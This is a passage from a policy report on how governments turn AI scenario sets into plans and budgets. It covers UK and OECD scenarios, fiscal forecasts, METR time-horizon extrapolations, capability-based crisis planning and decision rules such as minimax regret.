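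Whether scenarios help probably depends less on whether a task has a known best answer than on whether they direct attention to something relevant that people would otherwise have missed. The phone task and the business simulation both had a known best answer, but scenarios helped only in the simulation. In the phone task, there was nothing relevant that people would have missed without them. The fishery project also aimed to measure how often participants made the "right" decision, according to the Center for Climate Systems Research.

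The transport experts spent a morning on one scenario and saw the others after lunch, whereas the students saw the best and worst cases together on one page. Even so, the students seem to have relied mostly on whichever case matched the latest sales figure, so printing scenarios side by side does not guarantee that readers will weigh them all.

The transport workshops did more to keep participants considering every scenario. Someone from each group explained its votes, and everyone discussed a one-page summary showing which investments were useful in most scenarios and which in only some. These steps may have encouraged the move towards flexible options, but the researchers did not test them against a simpler presentation.

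### What carries over to planning for AI

The transport workshops are the best guide to how officials might use AI scenarios, because the participants included government planners and the investments were real. Their thirty-year horizon also meant that nobody could learn quickly whether a recommendation had been right, a problem that officials who plan for AI share. A ministry that sets up a retraining programme this year may not know until the 2030s whether it trained people for the right jobs, so unlike a player in a simulation, it can't quickly correct a habit of relying on the wrong scenario.

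The habit found in the phone experiment could be a particular problem for AI policy, where striking news arrives every few weeks. After the release of an impressive model, an official might take Take-Off more seriously and forget about Slow Burn. After the January 2026 headlines about delayed superintelligence, she might have done the opposite. Some of this shift would be justified, because a new measurement of AI abilities can contain real information, unlike a random week of phone sales. But changing her plans more than the news warrants would be a mistake, and an expensive one if she reversed them a few months later.

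Government decisions are also collective, whereas the transport experts and the students in the phone study answered individually. Committee discussion could correct individual errors if members had studied different scenarios, or make them worse if a senior member had already settled on one. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups, or appointing devil's advocates so that each scenario is properly considered, but they did not test either idea.

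The results from the port suggest that groups given different scenarios would favour different policies. That would be useful to a minister who heard from every group, but one who heard from a single group would get advice that depended on which scenario it happened to receive. The transport experts were also not accountable for their recommendations. Officials who have to defend a decision in parliament might be slower to change their minds, or might look harder for weaknesses in the original plan.

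A set of scenarios may change individual opinions without changing policy. *Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency's review of scenario studies, warns that well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people who matter or fit poorly into the organisation.

More flexible planning for AI would probably make sense, given how far apart the experts' dates are. A labour ministry could keep part of its retraining budget uncommitted and decide each year which courses to buy. But colleges may be unwilling to hire teachers or equip workshops for a course that could lose its funding within a year.

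After seeing several scenarios, the federal agency's experts still picked the least flexible option in half of their choices. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some experts may have wanted to start building whatever the future held, because American infrastructure was in such poor condition. Similarly, if an AI regulator would need skilled testers in every scenario, the government would gain little by waiting to hire them.

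## How governments turn scenarios into plans

A scenario set describes AI in general, so a department that wants to plan with it has to work out what each scenario would mean for its own services and then decide what to do. Scenarios can get left out at either step. The evidence on this process comes mostly from official documents and research about AI itself. It is weak on whether scenarios affect decisions, because planners usually describe their own work and rarely mention a decision that the scenarios changed.

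### The three recommended exercises

For its 2026 set, the Government Office for Science recommends backcasting, stress testing and testing against shocks.

In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there. A labour ministry might want most of the workers AI replaces to find similar jobs. For colleges to have enough retraining places by 2029, they must hire teachers in 2028, and the ministry must secure the money in 2027. Officials also separate the steps the UK can take alone from those that depend on others. They end up with a shared vision and a roadmap.

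For backcasting, the office lets officials write their own vision or list the outcomes they would want in any scenario. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article about the set, describes the method more narrowly, as choosing a desirable scenario and working back from it. An official who followed that description might well choose Augmented Growth for its economic boom. The UK could provide the training and rules that scenario needs, but it could not bring about the same rate of AI progress by itself.

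In a stress test, officials ask what would help or hinder a policy in each of the five scenarios, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. They then revise the strategy, listing its assumptions and the points at which it would have to change. Actions that help in several scenarios are natural candidates to come first. A department that does only the backcasting exercise has a plan for the future it hopes for, and a stress test would show how well that plan would work in the other scenarios.

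The third exercise tests a policy against shocks. A policy that everyone expects to work may fail, a trend may stop, or something unexpected may happen. In one of the office's examples, the safety checks agreed between government and the leading AI companies fail because nobody can evaluate a general system for every use. Another example is a welcome shock, in which every country supports the same safety standards. Officials finish with a list of weak points and contingency plans.

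Officials also ask whether a shock would make some of the scenarios more likely. They can answer this even though the scenarios have no probabilities attached, because they need only the direction of the change. For example, an official can judge that a shortage of computer chips would make the Slow Burn scenario more likely without saying how likely it was before.

### How the health department shortened the set

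The office's report includes a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its own strategies. The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which progress slows, and treated high AI capability as a "baseline assumption" instead of something that could vary.

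Its main reason was that the important question for health and care was how the UK would use, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It also found scenarios with advanced AI more useful for examining pressures on the whole system and the trade-offs they would force.

The department then gave four of the remaining uncertainties a meaning for health and care:

- **Access:** whether the system has the infrastructure to run AI on a large scale, and whom it would depend on.
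- **Security:** whether rules can manage the risks without making the UK less competitive.
- **Adoption:** how deeply AI becomes part of the system, and whether using it builds British expertise or ties the system to one supplier's platform.
- **Global cooperation:** whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much say it has over international standards.

It extended each scenario further into the future, under more extreme conditions, and compared the effects on patients, staff, equity and the health and care systems. Finally, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and revised the scenarios based on their answers.

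The department kept the most extreme scenario and both scenarios on the middle trajectory, and cut only the bottom of the range. It therefore avoided defaulting to a single middle case, a habit scenario planners warn about. It also named what it dropped and gave a reason that others can check, so it did not misread the set by the working test used here.

The reason is open to dispute, however, because it is still uncertain whether advanced AI will exist by 2030. The superforecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow progress a 45% chance, though their slow scenario differs from the British ones. The department's assumption is easier to defend for the years after 2030, which its extended scenarios also cover, because AI would have more time to catch up even if progress were slow until then.

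Dropping the two slow scenarios also narrowed the set in ways that have nothing to do with the speed of progress. These are the ranges of the office's original scores:

| Uncertainty | All five scenarios | The three that the department kept |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | 3–5 |
| Distribution | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Security | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Adoption | 1–5 | 4–5 |
| Displacement | 1–5 | 2–5 |
| Cooperation | 1–5 | 1–5 |

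The department wanted to know how deeply the health system would adopt AI, but in all three of its scenarios the wider economy adopts AI heavily. In the Slow Burn scenario, which would have provided a contrast, considerable public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare. That scenario would be the hardest test for a plan that relies on patients accepting an AI diagnosis.

Dropping Open Frontier, the scenario with the most competition among suppliers, also removes the clearest contrast for the department's question about dependence on one supplier. Both dropped scenarios include a market correction in 2028, so they were well suited to exploring what a hospital would do if its AI supplier went bankrupt.

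The scores cover only the original scenarios, so the department may have restored some of this variety when it rewrote them. The case study explains in detail how officials shortened the set but does not name a policy that changed, so the effect on their choices is unknown.

### How widely departments use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first set of scenarios "widely across government" and that the set is in regular demand. The health department's work is evidence about the second set, because it included Augmented Growth, a scenario the office added in 2026.

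The Government Office for Science wrote the first set for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which is also the set's clearest documented use. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warns that the scenarios as published may not suit every question about AI policy. A department that used them properly would therefore probably have had to adapt them, as the health department did with the later scenarios, but there is little public record of that work.

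Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops to help make the second set of scenarios. This shows wide interest, but it doesn't show whether they later used the scenarios in planning.

Departments keep most of their policy work private, so the office could be right despite the small number of published cases. The word "used" could also mean anything from holding a one-hour workshop to rewriting a budget. A short public record of each use would settle the matter if it included which scenarios the department considered, which it set aside and why, and what it then did differently.

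### Why a budget needs one base case

A health department can include three scenarios in its strategy, but a finance ministry has to tell each department how much it may spend, and the total has to fit one estimate of tax receipts. Suppose a government has promised to balance its budget and plans to spend £1,000 billion in five years' time. Its three AI scenarios put receipts at £960 billion, £1,000 billion and £1,070 billion. The lowest would require £40 billion in spending cuts or tax rises and the highest would leave £70 billion to spare, but the government can publish only one budget.

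Whichever method the government uses to set spending, it ends up with one figure. It could insist on balancing the budget in every scenario, but that would limit spending to £960 billion and make the worst scenario the base case. It could take the average, £1,010 billion, but that treats the three scenarios as equally likely, which nobody has justified.

In the UK that figure comes from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's official but independent forecaster. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), the OBR judges how likely the government is to meet its fiscal targets under a central forecast, the base case. It then runs a sensitivity test, using an alternative economic scenario to check whether the conclusion changes.

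The OBR is open about the uncertainty in its forecasts. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) explains that the OBR has surrounded its central forecasts with probability ranges, alternative scenarios and sensitivity tests since 2010. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) stresses that readers should place only limited confidence in the central forecast. But a government announces tax rises to meet a target under the central forecast, so the alternatives have much less influence on how much tax people pay.

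Productivity, or how much workers produce in an hour, is one of the most important assumptions in that forecast. *Navigating in the fog*, an analysis by the think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), traces its effect on the chancellor's main target, which is for receipts to cover day-to-day spending by 2029/30. If productivity grows more slowly, wages do too, and the government collects less income tax. Lower profits reduce corporation tax receipts, and weaker household spending reduces VAT receipts. The cost of benefits also falls more slowly as a share of the economy. A modest change in what forecasters expect from AI could therefore determine whether the government meets its target.

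Advanced AI could also break the usual link between productivity and tax revenue. In Take-Off, more of the income from a fast-growing economy goes to people who own assets, so higher productivity might bring in much less income tax than it would have in the past.

A test that only raises or lowers productivity would miss changes in who receives the gains. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) describes two such tests. In one, the recent weakness in productivity growth lasts throughout the forecast. In the other, it proves temporary and growth catches up. Both are sensible checks on an uncertain forecast.

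### Where AI went in two official forecasts

The 2026 fiscal risks report from the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has a baseline long-term scenario and several alternatives. A separate box discusses how AI might affect tax receipts and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. An official who takes only the baseline figures could easily overlook the box.

The timing of AI's benefits also limits their effect on the budget. According to *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, a summary by the news aggregator AllMind, the OBR thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade. It considers the figure highly uncertain and expects most of the effect in the second half of the decade, after its forecast ended. If the summary is accurate, this timing would explain how the OBR could expect a large benefit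 from AI while giving the chancellor little extra to spend.

As the forecast period moves forward each year, it will include more of the benefit. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October 2026 budget, runs to 2031–32. If the OBR still expects the gains to arrive in the early 2030s, its assumption about AI will matter more to each successive budget.

Ministers do not choose that assumption. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked the chancellor to request an OBR scenario in which AI speeds up productivity growth. The minister Emma Reynolds replied in HM Treasury's *Economic Situation* (2025) that all judgements about AI in the forecasts were for the OBR to make. When asked about the Treasury's own long-term modelling, she answered in HM Treasury's *Fiscal Policy* (2025) by describing the OBR's work.

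This division helps because a chancellor who could choose the base case might pick Augmented Growth to justify spending more. But it also means that the government's scenarios don't feed directly into its budget. The Treasury took part in the scenario workshops, but a separate body estimates how much AI will add to growth.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares non-partisan forecasts for the US Congress, includes an effect of AI in its base case. CBO (2026) expects the economy to grow by an average of 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, with AI supporting growth by raising productivity and other forces, such as lower immigration, holding it back. CBO expects wider use of AI to raise productivity growth further in later years, while an ageing population slows the growth of the workforce.

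The assumed effect is small. According to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, a summary from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036. If that applies every year, the economy will be about 1% larger after ten years than it would have been without AI. The journalists Lawder and Cowan call the boost "nominal".

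American officials have two base cases. The CBO expects growth of 1.8% a year through 2036, while the administration expects 3.0%. After ten years, the economy would be about 12% larger at the administration's rate than at the CBO's. The disagreement is partly about AI, but also about immigration and taxes, and a reader who sees only one forecast can't tell how much depends on AI.

The CBO's assumption is closest to Slow Burn, in which AI adds little to growth, although there is no sign that its forecasters used that scenario. The British health department assumed nearly the opposite about AI itself. Both can be right, because hospitals and companies may take years to make good use of a capable system. But a department whose strategy assumes advanced AI should check whether its budget accounts for what that AI would save or cost.

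### Contingencies, the worst case and resilience

Governments set budget totals using a base case, but they can still prepare for other futures. In their largely AI-drafted RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI scenarios as contingencies, the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. This means looking for scenarios that would be serious if they happened and that nobody has planned for.

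Governments also sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Expert staff who can test AI systems are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI may arrive soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if AGI will take longer. Officials who choose a policy that depends on a timeline should say so and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

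Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers, events any one of which should lead officials to revise plans that assume slow progress. In the first, AI systems show that they can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. In the second, AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both triggers would need more work before a ministry could use them. The first does not specify a success rate, and AI systems could complete half of such projects long before they complete 80% of them. The British office already saw early signs of weeks-long tasks when it published its scenarios in June 2026, so the missing rate could soon matter. The second trigger depends on records that AI companies hold and may not want to share. Sarma and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that companies measure automation in a standard way.

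They also warn against treating triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A trigger is therefore best used to start a review. Officials may still hold the review and do nothing, so it would help to name in advance who has to respond and by when.

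Different policies should respond to different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what an AI system can do in tests, even before a company releases it, because acting after an attack would be too late. Support for workers can respond to actual job losses, but new benefits and retraining systems take years to set up, so a labour ministry has to build them before it knows whether it will need them on a large scale.

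In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for more attention to the hardest futures. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which overturned an American president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult consequences. Chorev and Predd advise national security leaders to be ready to adapt, whether or not they expect AI to advance quickly.

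Those examples are persuasive about the harm of being unprepared, but in all three something bad did happen. Governments have also prepared for dangers that never arrived, and a fair test would count the resources spent on those preparations too. Chorev and Predd's advice is also not fully independent support for the RAND report, because both gave feedback on it.

Sarma and colleagues also set out the opposing case. Money spent on a speculative crisis cannot be spent on present problems, and hasty rules can burden small companies more than large ones, restrict open-source software and slow the use of AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. And if a small chance of catastrophe always justifies more spending, the argument sets no limit on how much a government should spend.

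People who expect slower change often recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", are well-known supporters of this approach. Sarma and colleagues cite their point that a dangerous AI ability does not automatically give attackers the advantage, because attackers also face practical obstacles. A hospital that fixes weaknesses in its software and can work on paper for a week is better protected against a cyberattack, whether an AI or a person planned it.

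Much of the disagreement is about how much time governments will have to adapt. If AI improves gradually, they can learn from small incidents and strengthen their defences before a large one. If it improves as quickly as in Take-Off, the first serious incident might be too large to recover from, and governments would need to restrict the AI systems themselves as well as build resilience. The two sides can still agree on many measures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems and protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, because these help at either speed.

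### From scenarios to a list of government abilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI scenarios "stay underused" because nobody turns them into a list of what a government must be able to do. This seems to contradict the Government Office for Science's claim that they are widely used, but neither claim comes with a count. Both could be true if departments often discuss the scenarios but seldom turn them into specific preparations.

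A scenario for 2030 without a probability has no obvious place in the British government's National Security Risk Assessment, which requires an estimate of likelihood, looks only two years ahead and leaves out risks with a chance below 1 in 100,000. Planning for the most likely danger can also fail when the details turn out differently. Influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19.

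Mengesha and colleagues instead propose starting with many possible crises and looking for abilities that would help in a lot of them. By "capability" they mean something a government can do, such as cutting off access to an AI system, not something AI can do.

They built a library of 28 crises, though one of their figures counts 29, in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for crises to match all eight combinations of answers. They did this to avoid an accidental bias like that of an American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

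For each ability and crisis, the researchers asked whether the ability would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the ability's effectiveness and harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3.

A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, an ability passes in a crisis if it meets a need, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Cutting off an AI system might pass in a crisis where that system is out of control, but fail in one where it has already helped someone make a weapon. An ability's overall result is the share of crises in which it passes. Under a stricter rule, only abilities that score 3 for effectiveness pass.

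In a pilot, most rules for ranking abilities produced similar results. Getting government institutions to act together and working with other countries came first under nearly all of them. Coordination was useful in almost every crisis but seldom enough to end one. Getting institutions to act together counted as decisive in 4% of crises, compared with 32% for containing an AI system that was already in use.

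The pilot also suggested that governments could not improvise most of what they would need. Without preparation, a government would fall short of what the crises required by 62% for loss of control and by 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could help more. In some loss-of-control crises, as many as 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so having most of them might not be enough.

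These results show how the method works but are too preliminary to guide spending. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 abilities, with at most two raters for each. Some ratings concern actions that no government has ever taken, so they are informed guesses. Rating the whole table would take 1,820 judgements per person, and the team identifies expert time as the main obstacle. They tried using language models as raters but say the models first need to be checked against human experts.

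The problem of probabilities also affects this method. When every crisis has equal weight, the ranking depends on which crises are in the library, just as the number of scenarios matters in an equally weighted AI set. Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with the five British scenarios and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them. But only about 14% of the crises fitted Slow Burn, and the library as a whole was closer to Take-Off. An official who expects slow progress would have good reason to want a different library. A labour ministry would too, because mass unemployment is not one of the four classes of crisis.

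A government can use the table to decide what to have ready, but the table does not set triggers for when to pay for it. RAND's approach could supply those triggers, for example by linking spending on containment to what AI systems do in tests. The UK already has a process in which it could use such a list. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment, led by the Cabinet Office with help from the Government Office for Science, examined 23 of the government's abilities to respond to emergencies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, however, the government has not named a body to work out which abilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

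## Testing whether a plan depends on the choice of scenarios

Two departments can follow the same guidance and still produce different plans because they started with different sets of scenarios. A sensitivity test can reveal this dependence by changing the scenarios, their weights or their assumptions and checking whether the plan changes.

An official can test a scenario's inputs, such as its starting point and rate of progress, to see whether AI would reach the stage it describes by the stated date. She can also test the policy conclusion by checking whether the same policy still looks best when she drops a scenario or changes its weight. A plan can pass the second test even when a scenario fails the first. For example, if a ministry would fund the same retraining scheme whether AI could do a month's work in 2028 or in 2031, a three-year error in the scenario would not change that decision.

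The evidence on inputs is directly about AI, but most of it comes from software tasks. The only support for conclusions is an invented example and a case from river management. These can show how such a test works, but not how a real AI policy would do.

### When AI would do a month's work

In both the OECD and British sets, part of the description of continued progress is that AI in 2030 can do tasks that take a person about a month. A reader can check that date using time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

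In May 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80% success was 3.1 hours. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so the horizon has to become 54 times longer (167 ÷ 3.1) to reach one month of work. That is about 5.75 doublings (log₂ 54).

AI reaches month-long software tasks before 2030 whether each doubling takes four months or seven. The 5.75 doublings needed would take 23 months at the faster rate, finishing in April 2028, and 40 months at the slower rate, finishing in September 2029.

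Both rates have some support. Seven months is METR's original estimate, which the OECD paper uses. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, with a newer set of tasks, and 165 days with the old set. The Government Office for Science cites horizons of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. These imply a doubling roughly every three months, but a rate based on only two measurements is unreliable.

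The date also depends on the success rate and on what counts as a month:

| Starting point | Length of a month | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 167 working hours | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 730 hours, counting nights and weekends | 7.88 | December 2028 | December 2030 |
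| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 167 working hours | 3.80 | May 2027 | May 2028 |

These dates span more than three and a half years, although all assume that progress continues at a steady rate. Two officials could agree about the trend and still disagree about the year because one requires AI to succeed 80% of the time and the other only 50%.

The rate may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar limit. The computing power used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold a year, but it can grow only about fourfold a year once it approaches the total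 available for training. If horizons doubled every four months until January 2027 and every seven months after that, AI would first complete month-long tasks with 80% success in March 2029.

### The OECD's own extrapolation

The trend extrapolation in the OECD paper starts from GPT-5, which could complete software tasks of 137 minutes half the time, and assumes a different pace for each scenario:

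| Scenario | Assumption | Software task length in mid-2030, at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The horizon doubles once and then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The horizon doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a month |

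The days in this table are 24 hours long. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours, which is 24 of these days but three and a half months of full-time work. A reader who took "24 days" to mean about one month at work would underestimate the task length in this scenario by a factor of more than three. If a month means 167 working hours, the OECD's own trend reaches month-long tasks around the middle of 2029.

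The paper's text also misstates GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes. Its table correctly gives 137 minutes, which matches METR's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 24 days are based on the table's figure. Starting from 217 minutes would have made every later date about four and a half months earlier.

The assumption behind Progress Accelerates has a much larger effect. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), however many there are. The formula therefore implies that AI will complete tasks of any length within six years, regardless of the evidence about AI. If each doubling takes 30% less time instead, the limit is about 23 months.

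Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary and test other values. The scenario could arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. This is a proper sensitivity test of an input, and it leaves the date very uncertain, with a range of ten years.

The extrapolation also gives different results for different kinds of work. If progress continues, AI in mid-2030 can do web tasks that take 14 days, control a simulated robot arm for tasks that take two days, and drive for one day without a person intervening. The driving horizon started at 93 minutes and was doubling only every 20 months. At that rate it would reach 167 hours in about 2037, so a transport ministry that applied the software trend to driving could be wrong by most of a decade.

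### From test tasks to real work

A month-long horizon on METR's tests would not mean that AI could do an employee's job for a month. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score them. Most real jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

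METR also bases its human times on paid, skilled professionals who have little of the background knowledge that someone in the job would have, so they probably take longer. If an insider needs a third of the time, 3.1 hours in the test is only about one hour of insider work. Reaching a month of insider work then takes another 1.6 doublings, which adds 6 to 11 months.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average would be of little use to a ministry whose work resembled the tasks GPT-5 always failed.

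METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon of 167 hours is more than ten times longer, so METR would need new tasks to tell whether AI had reached it. The existing data can't rule out a stall either. METR finds that steady doubling fits its results better than a straight line does, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But a curve that will later flatten looks much like steady doubling at first, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it would flatten.

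Studies of AI on real work have found mixed results. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test with precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations, in which graders rated the leading AI system's work as good as or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI coding assistants did not make programmers more productive in their own area of expertise, although other studies found gains. Both the test and the trial used systems from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of a gap between tests and work than of its current size.

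The scenarios also require AI to do more than complete long tasks. In the British trajectory of continued progress, AI rarely makes errors, learns from experience and maintains working relationships by email. The Government Office for Science stresses that its higher-capability scenarios are not simply extensions of any one benchmark. If AI became able to complete month-long software tasks in 2028, the rest of the scenario might not arrive until 2030 or later.

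Seeing AI complete longer tasks also wouldn't reliably show which scenario was coming true. In the two British scenarios where progress slows, AI still completes software tasks that take an expert days. The 80% horizon has to double about three times to go from 3.1 hours to three working days, which means 2027 or early 2028. Progress in those two scenarios doesn't slow until after 2028. An official who saw AI complete three-day tasks in early 2028 could therefore be in any of the five scenarios.

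### How old the starting point is

A scenario set is already somewhat out of date when it is published, because writing, review and approval take months. The effect on its starting point depends on how fast AI is improving. If horizons double every four months, a delay of *m* months makes them 2^(*m*/4) times longer:

| Set | Latest evidence | Published | Delay | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
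|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| OECD | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Second British set | February 2026, for time horizons | June 2026 | 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| First British set | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months | 19 times | 5.4 times |

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its set from August 2024 to April 2025, revising it to include major developments. That kept the delay short, but officials will use any set for months or years after it appears. An official who opened the OECD paper in October 2026 would be working from year-old evidence, and horizons would have grown by a factor of between 3.3 and 8 in that year.

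The delay matters most for a stall, because that scenario is defined by its starting point. In the OECD's version, AI in mid-2030 is limited to software tasks of about four hours, but it could already do tasks of about 12 hours when the paper came out. A stall was still possible, since AI could stop improving at 12 hours. An official planning for one should keep the scenario and replace its starting point.

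Doing the same for Progress Continues gives a much longer horizon for 2030. If the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, the OECD's own rate, it reaches about 2,100 hours in mid-2030, or roughly a year of full-time work. The original extrapolation gave three and a half months.

Part of the increase from 137 minutes to 12 hours comes from changes in how METR measures. Its newer tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the model was the same, which accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.4 doublings. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations. An official who updates a starting point should therefore check that the old and new figures come from the same version of the test.

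### One decision under three sets of weights

Even a scenario with a well-tested date may have no effect on the decision. An official can check this by estimating how each policy would do in each scenario and seeing which policy does best under different assumptions.

Suppose a labour ministry is choosing among three policies. Policy A keeps the existing small retraining scheme. Policy B is a large programme that trains people for new office jobs. Policy C combines a smaller programme with payments that start automatically when unemployment rises. These invented figures show each policy's net benefit in hundreds of millions of pounds:

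| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| B | 6 | 10 | −3 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Policy A is cheap and does well if few people lose their jobs, but it leaves the country unprepared for a take-off. Policy B does best if progress continues, but in a take-off it trains people for jobs that AI soon does too. Policy C doesn't lose money in any of the scenarios, but it isn't outstanding in any of them either.

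An official who takes the middle scenario as her base case looks only at the second column and chooses B. If she weights the three scenarios equally, she averages each row. A gets −2, B gets 4.33 (6 + 10 − 3, divided by 3) and C gets 5.33, so she chooses C.

Now suppose she weights the five British scenarios equally, which gives the three trajectories weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. A scores 1.6, B scores 5.8 (0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 3) and C scores 5.6. She would choose B again, although she has learned nothing new about AI or the policies.

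She can also work out how probable a take-off must be to change the answer. If that probability is *p* and the other two scenarios split the rest equally, the average is 8 − 11*p* for B and 6 − 2*p* for C. These are equal when *p* is 2/9, or about 22%, so she should choose B if *p* is lower than that and C if it is higher.

This is more useful than either average because she no longer needs an exact probability. If she is confident that the chance of a take-off is below 15%, she can choose B without settling whether it is 5% or 10%. If she thinks it could be from 10% to 35%, she can't choose by comparing averages and has to decide how much she minds a bad outcome.

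The figures in the payoff table depend on values as well as facts. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they have different goals, constraints and attitudes to risk. For example, a finance ministry and a labour ministry could agree on every probability but enter different payoffs if the finance ministry counted only the effect on the budget and the labour ministry also counted the harm that long unemployment does to people.

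### Regret

Another approach does without probabilities. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result that any of the policies could have achieved there. In the slow scenario, the best result is A's 10. B gets 6, so its regret is 4, and C's is 5. The best result is 10 if progress continues and 4 in a take-off, which gives:

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
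|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is C, because it never leaves the ministry more than 5 worse off than the best option would have.

If the ministry drops the take-off scenario, the largest regrets become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and it chooses B rather than C. If it drops the slow scenario instead, as the British health department did with its two slow scenarios, it still chooses C. The ministry needs the figures to tell which scenario it can drop without changing its choice, so it makes sense to run the test before shortening a set.

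An advantage of regret over equal weights is that splitting a scenario in two doesn't change the answer. If the ministry replaced continued progress with two scenarios that had the same payoffs, every policy's largest regret would stay the same. But the answer does depend on which extreme scenarios are in the set, so a publisher can decide the outcome by adding a more severe take-off or leaving it out.

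Regret can also change when someone adds a policy that nobody would choose. Suppose a consultant proposes Policy D, which gains 13 if progress is slow and loses 30 in either of the other scenarios. The best result in the slow scenario is now 13, so B's regret there rises from 4 to 7 and C's from 5 to 8. These are now each policy's largest regret, so the ministry would switch from C to B because of a policy it had rejected. An official should therefore remove hopeless options before calculating regret, and be suspicious if a decision depends on one.

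Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for harder scenarios often produces measures that also work in easier ones. Policy C fits that description, but if progress continues, the ministry gives up £300 million compared with Policy B. The table doesn't show whether the protection is worth that much, so a minister would have to judge that herself.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

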